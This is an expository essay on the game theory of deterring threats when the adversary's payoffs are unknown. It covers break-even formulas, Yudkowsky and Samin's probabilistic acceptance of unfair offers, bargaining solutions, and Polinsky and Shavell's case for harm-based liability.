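# Calibrated retaliation when the adversary's payoffs are unknown

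## What it takes to make a threat unprofitable

In calibrated retaliation, the target of a threat sets its response so that making the threat earns the other side nothing, and tries to let the other side know this in advance. Writers on nuclear deterrence, kidnapping, ransomware and contract law have worked on versions of this problem. If both sides know what each stands to gain and lose, they can work out the right response with simple algebra. Usually they do not know, and a response that seems exactly right on average can still leave many threats profitable.

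The threatener demands something and says it will do harm if the target refuses. The target then chooses how to respond, including whether to retaliate.

### Threats and warnings

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) reserves "threat" for a declaration that one will do, in some contingency, what one would "manifestly prefer not to do" if the contingency arose. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, that is a threat. The threatened harm serves only to back the demand, so a threatener who expects refusal has no reason to make the threat. Someone giving a warning will act however firm the other side is.

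*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a short analysis of blackmail games, expresses the same idea as an ordering of outcomes. Surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener but worse for the target than the default, in which nobody makes a threat. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than it would be after dropping the threat or in the default.

Much then depends on what the default is. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) calls a threat "contrived" if the harmful act would not have happened in a world where the speaker could make no threat. A contrived threat can still be credible, meaning that the speaker would now go through with it. For example, a contractor who withholds work day by day until the client agrees to pay more may be credible, since the client is likely to give in before the losses mount up, but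 the contractor would have done the work if there had been no prospect of extra money.

The distinction matters when a threatener first takes on obligations that make inflicting the harm its best option, and only then announces its demand. Schelling treats taking on the obligations as the first step in threatening, and the later announcement as in effect a warning. Elhauge treats the whole sequence as a threat, because the threatener would never have taken on the obligations if it could not have told anyone about them. Elhauge's baseline is better for working out whether a threat is profitable, since that depends on comparing making the threat with never having set out to make it.

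### The net gain in symbols

The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes a case in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Let *B* be the benefit to the threatener if the target gives in (here $1,000), *C* the cost of carrying out the threat if the target refuses ($500), and *P* any punishment the threatener then suffers on top. Let *g* be the probability that the target gives in. The threatener's net gain *N*, meaning what it expects from making the threat minus what it would have had without it, is

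*N* = *gB* − (1 − *g*)(*C* + *P*)

The equation sets the threatener's payoff from not threatening to zero. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019), a game-theoretic study of ransomware, does the same and notes that this loses no generality. The equation also assumes that the threatener carries out its threat if the target refuses. If it can instead drop a refused threat without loss, *C* is zero and only the punishment deters it.

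The target controls two of these quantities: how often it gives in, and how hard it punishes. Setting *N* to zero and solving for each in turn gives

*g*\* = (*C* + *P*) / (*B* + *C* + *P*)

*P*\* = *gB* / (1 − *g*) − *C*

If Bob has no means of punishing Alice, *g*\* is 500/1,500, so her threat breaks even when he pays one time in three and makes money if he pays more often. A punishment of $500 raises the break-even rate to one half. If Bob is timid and pays nine times in ten, he needs to impose a punishment of $8,500 when he refuses, just to make her break even. A target that never pays needs no punishment, because the threatener already loses *C*. If punishment follows only refusal, no amount of it protects a target that always pays.

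*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers a rule of thumb that extortion works well only if the threatener could gain more than it could lose, a ratio above 1. Alice's ratio is 2, but it would be 0.2 if the button cost her $5,000. By the equation, the rule is exact when the target gives in half the time. If the target gives in more often, a threatener can profit with a ratio below 1. Even with the $5,000 button, Alice profits if Bob pays more than five times in six.

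Punishment can also come from outside and fall on a threatener that got what it asked for. In 1976 the economist Reinhard Selten built a model of kidnapping with this feature, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out and extend. The kidnapper's expected gain in Selten's version is

*aW* / (1 + *a*) − *qX*

where *W* is the family's loss if the hostage dies, *a* is a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the kidnapper kills in anger at a low offer, *q* is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, and *X* is the penalty after capture if the hostage went free. If *W* is 300 and *a* is one half, the first term comes to 100, and with a one-in-five chance of capture the penalty has to exceed 500 before kidnapping stops paying. The family pays in full throughout. There is a twist in how *q* works. The family gets its money back if the police succeed, so a better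 police force makes it willing to pay a larger ransom, and the kidnapper raises the demand by just enough to keep the expected takings where they were. All of the deterrence comes from *qX*.

*P* must also be compared with the probability of punishment when there was no threat. Myerson (2018) observes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the probability of punishing after a provocation minus the probability of punishing without one. If a hot-tempered target would punish with probability 0.8 after a threat and 0.3 without one, a penalty of 1,000 deters only as much as a penalty of 500 that is certain after a threat and never imposed otherwise.

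### Why the response has to come first

Once Alice has her finger on the button, Bob can lose $1,000 or lose everything. If he believes her and decides at that point, he pays, as would anyone else who reasoned one case at a time. That puts *g* at 1 and makes the threat worth the full $1,000. Punishing her afterwards is no more attractive, since he would lose something by it and get nothing back. By Schelling's definition, a target that says it will punish is therefore making a threat of its own.

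The target can therefore achieve the low *g* and high *P* that the algebra recommends only through commitment, which means fixing its response and making it known before the other side moves. Schelling argues that the target must show obstinacy or disbelief before the threatener commits itself, because doing so is no use once a messenger arrives with a threat already locked in. Slantchev's political science lectures, *National Security Strategy* (2014), sort the means of commitment into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs (by staking a reputation, for example) and manipulating risk. The most extreme device is a response that fires automatically. It is perfectly credible but, as Slantchev stresses, extremely dangerous, because a system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to a stray satellite.

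Threateners can use the same devices. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would lose by not following through, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. Ellsberg concedes that the analysis rests on subjective estimates of the payoffs, so the answer to successful blackmail is more an art than a matter of logic.

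### When the target cannot see the payoffs

Bob may know what Alice is asking for, but he is much less likely to know how badly she wants it, how much she would lose by pressing the button, or how much a given punishment would hurt her. Game theorists model this uncertainty with *types*. A type is one possible version of the threatener, with its own payoffs. Only the threatener knows its type. The target has beliefs about how likely each type is.

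Take the simplest spread. The benefit to the threatener lies anywhere from 0 to 100, each value as likely as any other, and the target fixes the punishment at 50. Treat both figures as already weighted by their probabilities, so that the net gain is just the benefit minus 50. (A target that gives in half the time and punishes each refusal with 100 produces exactly these numbers, if the full prize runs from 0 to 200 and the threat costs nothing to carry out.)

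The punishment equals the average benefit of 50, so the average type gains nothing from a threat. But a type with a benefit of 90 gains 40, and one with a benefit of 10 would lose 40. Half the types profit, by up to 50 and by 25 on average. The other half can see that they would lose and don't make threats, so their losses never offset those gains, and every threat that is made comes from a type that profits from it.

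"Zero expected gain" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the net gain from threatening is zero when averaged over every type of threatener the target thinks possible, or that it is zero or less for each type that might make the threat. Only the second condition removes the reason to threaten, because threateners do not base their decisions on the target's average.

The target also cannot correct a punishment set at the average benefit by learning from experience. An adversary type that still threatens when the punishment is 50 has a benefit above 50, and such types have an average benefit of 75. If the target raises the punishment to 75, types with benefits above 75 still profit. Raising it again to match their average gives 87.5. Each further increase closes half of the remaining gap to 100, so the punishment reaches 100 only in the limit.

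| Punishment | Average net gain over all types | Types that still profit | Average profit of those types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | half | 25 |
| 75 | −25 | a quarter | 12.5 |
| 100 | −50 | none | none |

At 100, the type at the top breaks even and all the others would lose, most of them heavily. A type's *indifference point* is the response at which its net gain is zero, and the formula for *P*\* contains that type's own *B* and *C*. Types with different benefits or costs generally have different indifference points, so no single response can match them all. The target could do better if its response varied with something visible that tracked the hidden payoffs. The size of the demand is an obvious but imperfect candidate, since two threateners can demand the same $1,000 and face very different costs in carrying out the threat.

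Not knowing the other side's payoffs is a problem for threateners too. Cartwright and colleagues describe ransomware gangs that cannot tell how much a given victim would pay for its files. A gang that sets one ransom for everybody bases it on the average victim, and some victims refuse to pay.

### Missing low and missing high

Any fixed punishment in the middle of the range is too small for some types and too large for others. Undershooting means punishing a type by less than it takes to bring its net gain down to zero. That type then makes its threat, and the target either gives in or suffers the harm. Overshooting means punishing by more than it takes, and its drawbacks, if any, are less obvious.

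Schelling gives a reason to think that threatening more punishment than necessary has no downside. Someone who makes a promise has to deliver when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only when it fails. If the threat works, it makes no difference that a smaller one would have worked too.

But threats do fail. The message may get lost, or the adversary may want something quite different from what you supposed. To illustrate Schelling's model of this, suppose an adversary gains 1 by defying you unpunished and loses 4 if you punish it. Any chance of punishment above one in five is then enough to deter it. Suppose also that you gain 1 if it complies and lose 10 if you punish it, and that one time in ten it defies you regardless. Threatening certain punishment has an expected value of −0.1, so you would do better to make no threat. Threatening a chance of just over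 one in five has an expected value of about 0.7. Making punishment certain wins no extra compliance, but it increases your expected loss when the adversary defies you anyway.

That minimum threat depends on there being only two types of adversary. Schelling's example is burglars who steal for money, who can be deterred, and burglars who steal for fun, who cannot. If payoffs vary smoothly across the population, each increase in the threat deters a few more adversaries, and there is no smallest sufficient threat. The target has to weigh the additional adversaries it deters against the damage when deterrence fails.

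Myerson adds that too much bluster can do harm even before anything has gone wrong. It can lead an adversary to doubt that it will be left alone if it behaves, and an adversary that expects punishment either way may prefer to fight now.

### Six answers

The target can refuse with a calculated probability, giving in less often the more the threatener demands. It can base its punishment on its own loss (harm-based punishment, or proportional response), which it can measure, rather than on the offender's gain (gain-based punishment), which it often cannot. If the two parties will meet repeatedly, it can retaliate in kind but forgive some fraction of offences, so that a single mistake does not start an endless cycle of retaliation. It can threaten a punishment far larger than any type of threatener is likely to gain and count on never having to carry it out. It can retaliate in limited steps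 and see after each one whether the other side stops. Or it can commit to a response somewhat firmer than the one it estimates would make the threatener indifferent, because a threatener that breaks even has no reason to hold back, and a small error in the estimate can make the threat profitable.

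## Refusing just often enough that the threat does not pay

A target who cannot punish anyone can still decide how often to give in. Alice would have broken even on her threat if Bob paid her one time in three, so he could have removed her incentive to make it by letting her know that he would pay slightly less often. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written widely on decision theory, and Mikhail Samin, who applied Yudkowsky's ideas about unfair offers to threats, recommend this as a general policy. The target gives in to most small demands and to fewer large ones, but never often enough for the threatener to profit on average.

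### Bargains that leave both sides worse off

The idea began as a bargaining puzzle in Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two players face four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players can read each other's programs, so each knows in advance which deals the other would accept. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8. One player offers to cooperate in three of the rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the player making the offer 14 points and the other 9.

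Since 9 is more than 8, a player considering only this deal would take it. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because anyone who could see that it accepts such deals would never offer it a better one. But flat refusal can hurt both players. Suppose the other player honestly believes that 13 to 11 is fair. If neither gives way, both get 8, and each loses several points over a one-point disagreement.

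Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than it would have been with the fair one. A player that considers 12 each fair can settle for 10 while the other gets 11. The other player then loses a point by insisting on better terms, so nobody gains by professing a self-serving idea of fairness. A player could prepare a series of such fallbacks. If it considered 100 each fair, it could fall back to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then to 96 and 98.

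Settling for 10 and 11 when 11 and 13 is available leaves both parties worse off. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* (2016), an encyclopedia entry that reports Yudkowsky's later thinking, traces the idea to Stuart Armstrong's proof that a bargaining rule cannot always capture all the available gains without giving the parties a reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky accepted some loss to avoid rewarding such lies and tried to keep it as small as possible.

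### From fallback bargains to probabilities

Many disputes have no intermediate deal. A hostage is either returned or not, but a family can adopt a policy of paying the ransom four times out of five. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested the same approach for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player offered 11 while the other insists on 13 accepts with 80% probability and otherwise defects throughout. The insistent player then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal. The player using this policy expects 10.4.

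The general rule follows from the same sum. Let *F* be what the threatener gets from the fair outcome, *D* what it gets if the target gives in to the demand, and *X* what it gets if the target refuses. If the target gives in with probability *g*, the threatener expects *gD* + (1 − *g*)*X*. This is less than *F* whenever

*g* < (*F* − *X*) / (*D* − *X*)

as long as the threatener likes the demand better than the fair outcome and the fair outcome better than a refusal. With *F* = 12, *D* = 13 and *X* = 8, the threshold is the commenter's 80%. For the greedier deal of 9 and 14 it drops to two-thirds.

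The break-even formula for Alice and Bob is a special case in which *F* is zero, because Alice gets nothing if she makes no threat. Her *D* is 1,000 and her *X* is −500, which again gives one-third. The rule also covers lopsided offers, where there is a joint gain to divide and "no deal" is a bad baseline, if *F* stands for a fair share of that gain.

In *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, Samin (2024) works through the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. If $5 each is fair and the proposer offers $4, then *F* is 5, *D* is 6 and *X* is 0, so the responder should accept with probability just under 5/6. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the probability drops to just under 5/9, which is still more than half.

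In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each loses 100 if neither swerves. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve they get nothing. Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. Against a driver who is set on going straight, the threshold is (2 + 100) / (5 + 100), or about 97%. If the target swerves 97% of the time, the other driver expects to gain 1.85, a little less than the 2 from agreeing to the toss. The target expects to lose about 4, which is more than the 1 it would lose by always swerving but less than the 100 it would lose by never swerving.

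### Three ways to answer a low offer

Always refusing does prevent exploitation. If a responder turns down everything below $5, a well-informed proposer has good reason to offer $5. If proposers always foresee the answer and act on it, this policy does as well as Samin's, because nobody makes a low offer. It does worse when a low offer arrives anyway, through a mistake or an honest disagreement. If the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks $4.99 is, flat refusal leaves them both with nothing. A responder using Samin's threshold would accept the $4.99 more than 99% of the time.

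A commenter on Samin's post had thought of another alternative, which was to accept each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so 40% for $4 and 10% for $1. If the share is *p*, the proposer expects *p*(1 − *p*) of the total, and so does best by offering half. Samin agreed that nobody could exploit this rule but pointed out that it rejects far more offers than necessary. Taken literally, it rejects even fair offers half the time.

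The table compares the policies by expected payoff in dollars, with the responder's first and the proposer's second in each pair. The last column shows the values at the threshold, and for low offers the actual policy's values are slightly lower.

| Offer | Refuse anything below $5 | Accept with probability equal to the share | Accept at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5.00 and 5.00 | 2.50 and 2.50 | 5.00 and 5.00 |
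| $4 | 0 and 0 | 1.60 and 2.40 | 3.33 and 5.00 |
| $1 | 0 and 0 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.56 and 5.00 |

The last column also shows a weakness in the threshold rule. A proposer that offers $1 instead of $5 costs the responder more than $4 but loses almost nothing itself, whereas flat refusal would have cost the proposer the full $5. The rule saves the most when a bad offer arrives, but only by barely penalizing the proposer, so it relies on proposers who will change their behaviour for a few cents.

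The rule's defenders see this mildness as a virtue. In *planecrash*, a work of online fiction by Yudkowsky, older children explain the rule to younger ones, and an adult repeats that it has nothing to do with retaliating harder against worse offers. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on using the rule in real life, quotes the reason that a low offer "could be an honest mistake". The target only chooses between the two outcomes the threatener has given it and never adds a new harm, and a threatener that gets a refusal knows that the target bears it no grudge.

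The rule also applies when a threatener claims to have committed itself first. If a proposer announces that it will offer $4 regardless, Samin's responder still accepts just under five times in six. The responder needs no doomsday machine to make it follow the rule. Yudkowsky and Samin favour logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses its answer knowing that others may have predicted it. Such an agent sometimes refuses the $4 because always accepting it would have invited the low offer. According to Arbital, however, nobody has derived the rule from such a theory.

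### Why the probability has to be slightly lower

At an acceptance probability of exactly 5/6, the proposer expects $5 whether it offers $5 or $4. The commenter who proposed accepting the 13-to-11 deal 80% of the time faced the same problem. Someone objected that the policy was still exploitable, since the insistent player gets its full 12 while the other drops to 10.4. The commenter answered that insisting brought no advantage, and that the target could always arrange for the other side to get slightly less than the fair amount. The full rule includes this reduction.

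Armstrong had suggested a different scheme in the same discussion, which gives each player what the *other* considers that player's fair share. The disputants above would get 11 and 12, so the accommodating player does better than with 80% acceptance and the insistent one does no worse. But a player's claims about fairness then don't affect its own payoff, so nothing discourages it from claiming more. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents who choose among equally good options by picking the one that is worst for everyone else. If claiming more doesn't lower their payoff, pirates can do as much damage as they like, but even a tiny penalty would stop them. The commenter added that noise causes the same problem, because the slightest error can sway an indifferent agent.

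Arbital gives a formula with such a penalty built in. A responder that considers $5 fair accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

The responder then accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.98 and the responder $3.32 on average. The exponent makes the penalty grow slowly as offers get worse, so an offer of $1 still gives the proposer about $4.97 on average.

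A penalty of this size may be too small if the proposer cannot tell which kind of responder it faces. Suppose you accept $3 with probability 70%, just under the threshold of 5/7. Offering you $3 is then worth $4.90 to the proposer, less than the $5 it gets from a fair offer. But if some responders are "doves" who accept $3 nine times in ten, offering them $3 is worth $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is a dove, the proposer does better on average by offering everyone $3, including you. To prevent this, you would have to refuse more often than your own threshold requires, to offset the doves' higher acceptance rate.

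Human responders seem to refuse low offers about often enough that making them does not pay. In one experiment that Arbital cites, they accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers, 27% of $2 offers and 20% of $1 offers. Offering $4 therefore earned the proposer $4.74 on average, slightly less than the $4.80 from an even split, but offering $1 earned $1.80, a much steeper penalty than Yudkowsky recommends. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking refused $4 too rarely. They accepted it 92% of the time, so proposers averaged $5.52 by offering them $4 and $4.95 by offering them $5.

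People are also much more willing to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter did not let the proposer offer more. This fits the reasoning behind the rule, which applies only when someone chose the offer with the likely response in mind. Arbital gives the example of a farmer, who has no reason to reject a field for yielding an "unfair" amount of grain.

### When the target cannot fill in the numbers

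In a laboratory game played for cash, anyone can work out roughly what the proposer stands to gain, but most targets of threats can't estimate the threatener's payoffs so easily. Samin advises targets who know nothing about those payoffs never to give in. He advises those with partial knowledge to give in rarely enough to be certain that their policy does not encourage the threat.

Being certain of deterring the threat is demanding, because the threat must be unprofitable for every possible type of threatener, not just on average. Suppose *F* is still 5 and *X* is still 0, and the target knows only that its surrender would be worth between 6 and 9 to the threatener. The table shows how much three types would gain by making the demand instead of accepting the fair outcome.

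| Probability of giving in | Type with *D* = 6 | Type with *D* = 7.5 | Type with *D* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 2/3 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5/9 | −1.67 | −0.83 | 0 |

If the target sets its rate for the middle of the range of *D*, it gives in two-thirds of the time, and every type with a *D* above 7.5 profits from the threat. To be safe, it has to give in just under 5/9 of the time. That rate is right for the greediest type but stricter than necessary for all the others.

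The extra strictness does no harm as long as it deters demands, but it lowers the target's expected payoff when a demand comes anyway. Suppose the target keeps 4 if it gives in and nothing if it refuses. Against a type whose *D* is 6, it could safely have given in five times in six and expected 3.33. Because it cannot rule out a *D* of 9, it gives in only five times in nine and expects 2.22. This loss arises in encounters with honest but mistaken opponents, and Yudkowsky wanted something gentler than flat refusal for their sake.

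Uncertainty about *X* can matter more. The less a refusal hurts the threatener, the less often the target can give in without making the threat worthwhile. If *F* is 5 and *D* is 6, the threshold is 83% when *X* is 0, 50% when *X* is 4 and only 9% when *X* is 4.9. A target that is unsure of both *D* and *X* has to plan for the worst combination. If *D* could be as high as 9 and *X* as high as 4, it can give in no more than one time in five.

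In Chicken, the 97% figure depends on knowing that the other driver dreads a crash as much as you do. If the other driver might lose only 10 in a crash, the safe probability of swerving falls to 80%, and your expected loss against someone who goes straight regardless rises from about 4 to about 21. If the other driver might not mind crashing at all, you can swerve only 40% of the time and expect to lose about 60. The rule's main advantage was avoiding most of the crashes that flat refusal would bring, and much of that benefit disappears when you don't know the other driver's payoffs.

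If *X* is at least *F*, no probability of refusal can deter the threatener. Even if the target always refuses, the threatener does as well as under the fair outcome when *X* equals *F*, and better when *X* is greater. Any chance that the target gives in adds to its expected payoff. The target would need some way of lowering *X*, such as punishment.

By Schelling's definition, a party that prefers to carry out its "threat" is giving a warning. A commenter objected to Samin with the example of a bank that will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage, and Samin agreed that the rule does not apply to it. But the target has to know something about *X* to tell a threat from a warning. A target that knew nothing about the other side's payoffs could not be sure it faced a threat, and might lose the house by following the advice to refuse. Even a target that is sure it faces a threat knows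 only that *X* is below *F*, and if *X* might be only slightly below, the safe probability is still close to zero.

### Second offers

The value of *X* also depends on the threatener's other opportunities after a refusal, as Yudkowsky warned in 2013. A buyer that gets only half the goods it wanted at an unfairly low price is not deterred if it can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

Making a second offer after a refusal works the same way. A commenter described a proposer that starts with the worst possible split and improves it a little after each refusal. If the responder treats every offer as a fresh game, it will probably accept a bad one before a fair one arrives. The commenter suggested that once the responder has refused an offer, it should ignore any later offer that is less than fair. Samin showed that this does not help, because a proposer can ask for $9, get it about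 half the time, and fall back on an even split otherwise, for an average of $7 against the responder's $3. In the formula, a guaranteed fair deal after refusal means that *X* equals *F*, so the highest safe probability of accepting the first offer is zero.

Samin therefore recommends rejecting all of such a proposer's opening offers, explaining the policy, and randomizing only once the proposer has reached its final offer. The commenter objected that people sometimes return with a better offer because they have learned something, such as how poor their alternatives are, and that a target that refuses to reopen talks will miss good deals. The target often cannot tell whether a better offer reflects new information or a bargaining tactic. This is the problem of hidden payoffs again, since the target lacks a reliable value for *X* in both cases.

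*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a rare case of someone trying this at work. Before a year-end review, the head of a risk analytics team at a financial technology company told their boss how likely they were to stay: 100% with the top rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with anything lower, and 50% if placed on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed. The case is weak evidence because the percentages were not based on any estimate of what the company would gain from an unfair rating, so nobody can tell whether they were low enough to deter one. The boss also did not see the roll, though the employee had offered a cryptographic way to check it. One commenter predicted that the same announcement would do lasting damage to trust in most workplaces. Another thought that a published chance of acceptance, unlike a fixed minimum,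 would tempt over-optimistic opponents to make a low offer and hope to get lucky.

### Whose idea of fairness?

Even with perfect knowledge of *D* and *X*, the target needs a value for *F*, and Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes that some "magical" solution supplies one. Two parties' satisfaction has no natural common unit, so "half each" has no fixed meaning unless they are dividing money. Arbital's example of a standard is the Shapley value, which credits each party with its average contribution to the joint gain, but another agent may prefer a different standard.

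Modest disagreements do little harm, as the case of $5 and $4.99 shows, but large ones are expensive even for the player with the inflated view. A responder convinced that it deserves $9 of the $10 will accept an even split only one time in five, so it can expect just $1 from that offer. Publishing a more aggressive schedule doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder should not accept with a probability equal to the *square* of the share it is offered. The proposer would then do best by offering two-thirds, which the responder would accept four times in nine. The responder would average about $2.96 and the proposer $1.48, so both would have done better with an even split. A proposer can also apply the same rule to a greedy responder. If the responder accepts nothing below $9, Arbital suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, which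 leaves the responder with $4.50 on average.

It is less clear whether anyone should change their idea of fairness after a run of refusals. The children in *planecrash* do, and they reject fewer offers as they converge on a shared standard. But if an agent lowers its idea of a fair share whenever it meets resistance, an opponent can push it lower by continuing to refuse. A commenter on Samin's post raised this worry, but also warned that without such learning the rule could be almost as wasteful as never giving in, since real disputes have many more dimensions than dividing a sum of money. Samin answered that children playing with other children should adjust their ideas in this way, but that adults dealing with complete strangers probably should not, especially not towards a lopsided standard.

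### Formal versions

Two lines of mathematical work have tried to make the idea rigorous. In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. If these sets satisfy a continuity condition, they share at least one outcome. The players then choose a shared outcome for which no other shared outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

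One of its examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation is worth 1 to each player, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other only 0.8. Each player insists that the other get 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. When both follow this rule, each gets about 0.77. That is nearly a quarter less than full cooperation would have given them, but cooperation survives even though their demands were incompatible.

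The second line of work concerns where a fair point that does not reward threats might come from. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by Diffractor, criticizes the CoCo value, an established method of dividing gains. Under this method, if a player acquires a costless way of hurting you that you would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it, so everyone has a reason to invent weapons.

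Diffractor's alternative, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), averages, over all possible orders of the players, how much each could gain by paying those after it just enough to cooperate. In the simplest case, only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. If his favourite action is worth $41 to him, she pays him just enough to leave him with $41 when he chooses the action that is best for the two of them together. Bringing a gun that he has no wish to fire does not change his share. But if he finds a way to gain $10 by doing her $100 of harm, she still has to pay him to refrain.

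Both constructions assume that every player's preferences are known. To calculate the ROSE value, Alice would need to know that Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him, and he would have an incentive to tell her it is worth more.

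## Matching the harm done

A target usually knows how much an offence harmed it much better than how much the offender gained. A shopkeeper can add up the bill for a smashed window, but can only guess how much the vandal enjoyed smashing it. Under harm-based punishment, the target inflicts as much harm on the offender as it suffered, without trying to estimate the offender's gain.

A punishment equal to the harm done deters the offender as long as the harm is bigger than the offender's gain. In the earlier example, the threatener's gain could be anything from 0 to 100. If the offence harms the target by 120, a punishment of 120 makes it unprofitable for every type, so the target doesn't need to know which type it faces. If the harm is only 80, types that gain more than 80 still profit. The target therefore only has to judge whether any type could gain more than the target would lose, which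 is often easier than estimating the gain.

### A $50 mistake

*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993), a paper on how courts should set damages, makes the economic case for this rule. Suppose an act earns someone $1,000, and a court trying to take away that gain estimates it at $950. The offender keeps $50, so the act is worth doing whether it causes $2,000 of harm or $200,000. If the court bases damages on the harm instead, it has to make a much larger error before the act is profitable. With $20,000 of harm, it would have to underestimate the harm by more than 95%.

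In the full model, many people each decide whether to do something that brings them a gain *g* and causes someone else a harm *h*. They know both figures and care only about their expected profit. The court sees each figure with an error that averages zero. Under a negligence rule, it punishes an act only if the observed harm exceeds the observed gain. Polinsky and Shavell judge the outcome by social welfare, which is the total gain from the acts people carry out minus the total harm. By this standard, an act should go ahead if *g* is greater than *h*.

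If the court makes no errors, harm-based and gain-based liability work equally well. Someone whose gain is smaller than the harm would lose money by acting under the harm-based rule and break even under the gain-based rule. The model assumes that people who would only break even don't act.

Suppose the court makes errors that people can foresee. If it misjudges only the gain, harm-based liability still stops every act that does more harm than good, but gain-based liability fails to stop such an act whenever the court underestimates the gain, even by a cent.

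If the court misjudges the harm as well, either measure can be better. Suppose an act brings a gain of $100 and does $95 of harm, but the court estimates the gain at $90 and the harm at $105. Harm-based liability deters this act even though it does more good than harm, while gain-based liability does not. But errors about gains are more dangerous than errors about harm. Harm-based liability is better once the errors about harm are small enough, however large the errors about gains, whereas gain-based liability can remain worse however small the errors about gains become. If an offender is undeterred because the court slightly underestimated the harm, his gain is close to that harm, so the loss to society is small. If he is undeterred because the court underestimated his gain, he may do any amount of harm.

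Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a million people whose gains and harms each vary evenly and independently from $1 to $100. The table shows total welfare in millions of dollars.

| Largest error about gain | Largest error about harm | Gain-based liability | Harm-based liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 16.665 | 16.665 |
| $1 | $1 | 11.270 (down 32%) | 16.658 (down less than 1%) |
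| $1 | $25 | 10.795 (down 35%) | 15.948 (down 4%) |

The 32% loss arises because the court sometimes underestimates gains. When its maximum error is $1, the court is about equally likely to estimate a gain a dollar too low, exactly right or a dollar too high. Roughly a third of the people whose acts do more harm than good can therefore expect to keep a dollar, and they go ahead. The loss would be much the same if the court underestimated their gains by $10, because it depends on how often the court underestimates gains and hardly at all on the size of the error. Harm-based liability still does far better in the last row, where the court's errors about harm are up to 25 times as large as its errors about gains.

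When people cannot foresee the court's errors, overestimates and underestimates of the gain do not cancel out under a negligence rule, because a court that overestimates the gain by enough will find the act justified and charge nothing. Suppose an act with a gain of $60 does $95 of harm. The court always gets the harm right, but it estimates the gain at $50 four times in five and at $100 the fifth time, which is correct on average. The fifth time, it finds no fault. Under gain-based liability the offender expects to pay 0.8 × $50 = $40, so the act is worth doing. Under harm-based liability the expected payment is 0.8 × $95 = $76, so the act is not worth doing. Polinsky and Shavell prove that harm-based liability is the better measure whenever people cannot foresee the errors, without exceptions like the one above.

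When a target commits itself to a punishment, its situation is closer to the case in which offenders foresee the errors, because a threatener that knows its own gain can immediately tell whether the announced punishment is too low.

Harm-based punishment also works better than gain-based punishment when an act only sometimes does harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe an act that gains someone $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If a court takes away the gain only when the harm occurs, the offender expects to pay $50 and goes ahead. If the court charges for the harm instead, the offender expects to pay $250 and doesn't go ahead.

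The offender's gain is sometimes easier to estimate than the victim's loss. When a factory saves money by leaving out pollution controls, an inspector can look up the price of the equipment, but the harm to the people who breathe the smoke is hard to trace. Polinsky and Shavell still lean towards using a rough estimate of the harm, since when the harm is large, even a rough estimate will usually exceed the saving. But they concede that penalties cost money to impose. In American injury lawsuits not involving cars, the parties spent nearly a dollar on legal fees and related expenses for every dollar of liability. A smaller penalty may be cheaper to impose, so a court might do best to charge the estimated gain plus enough extra to cover most underestimates of it.

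### Punishment that only takes away the profit

Lawyers call gain-based punishment "disgorgement". Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, points out that an offender that gives up exactly its net gain is as well off as if it had never offended, so deterring it requires some further loss, such as legal fees or damage to its reputation. Courts nevertheless often treat disgorgement as a harsh remedy that leaves nobody a reason to offend.

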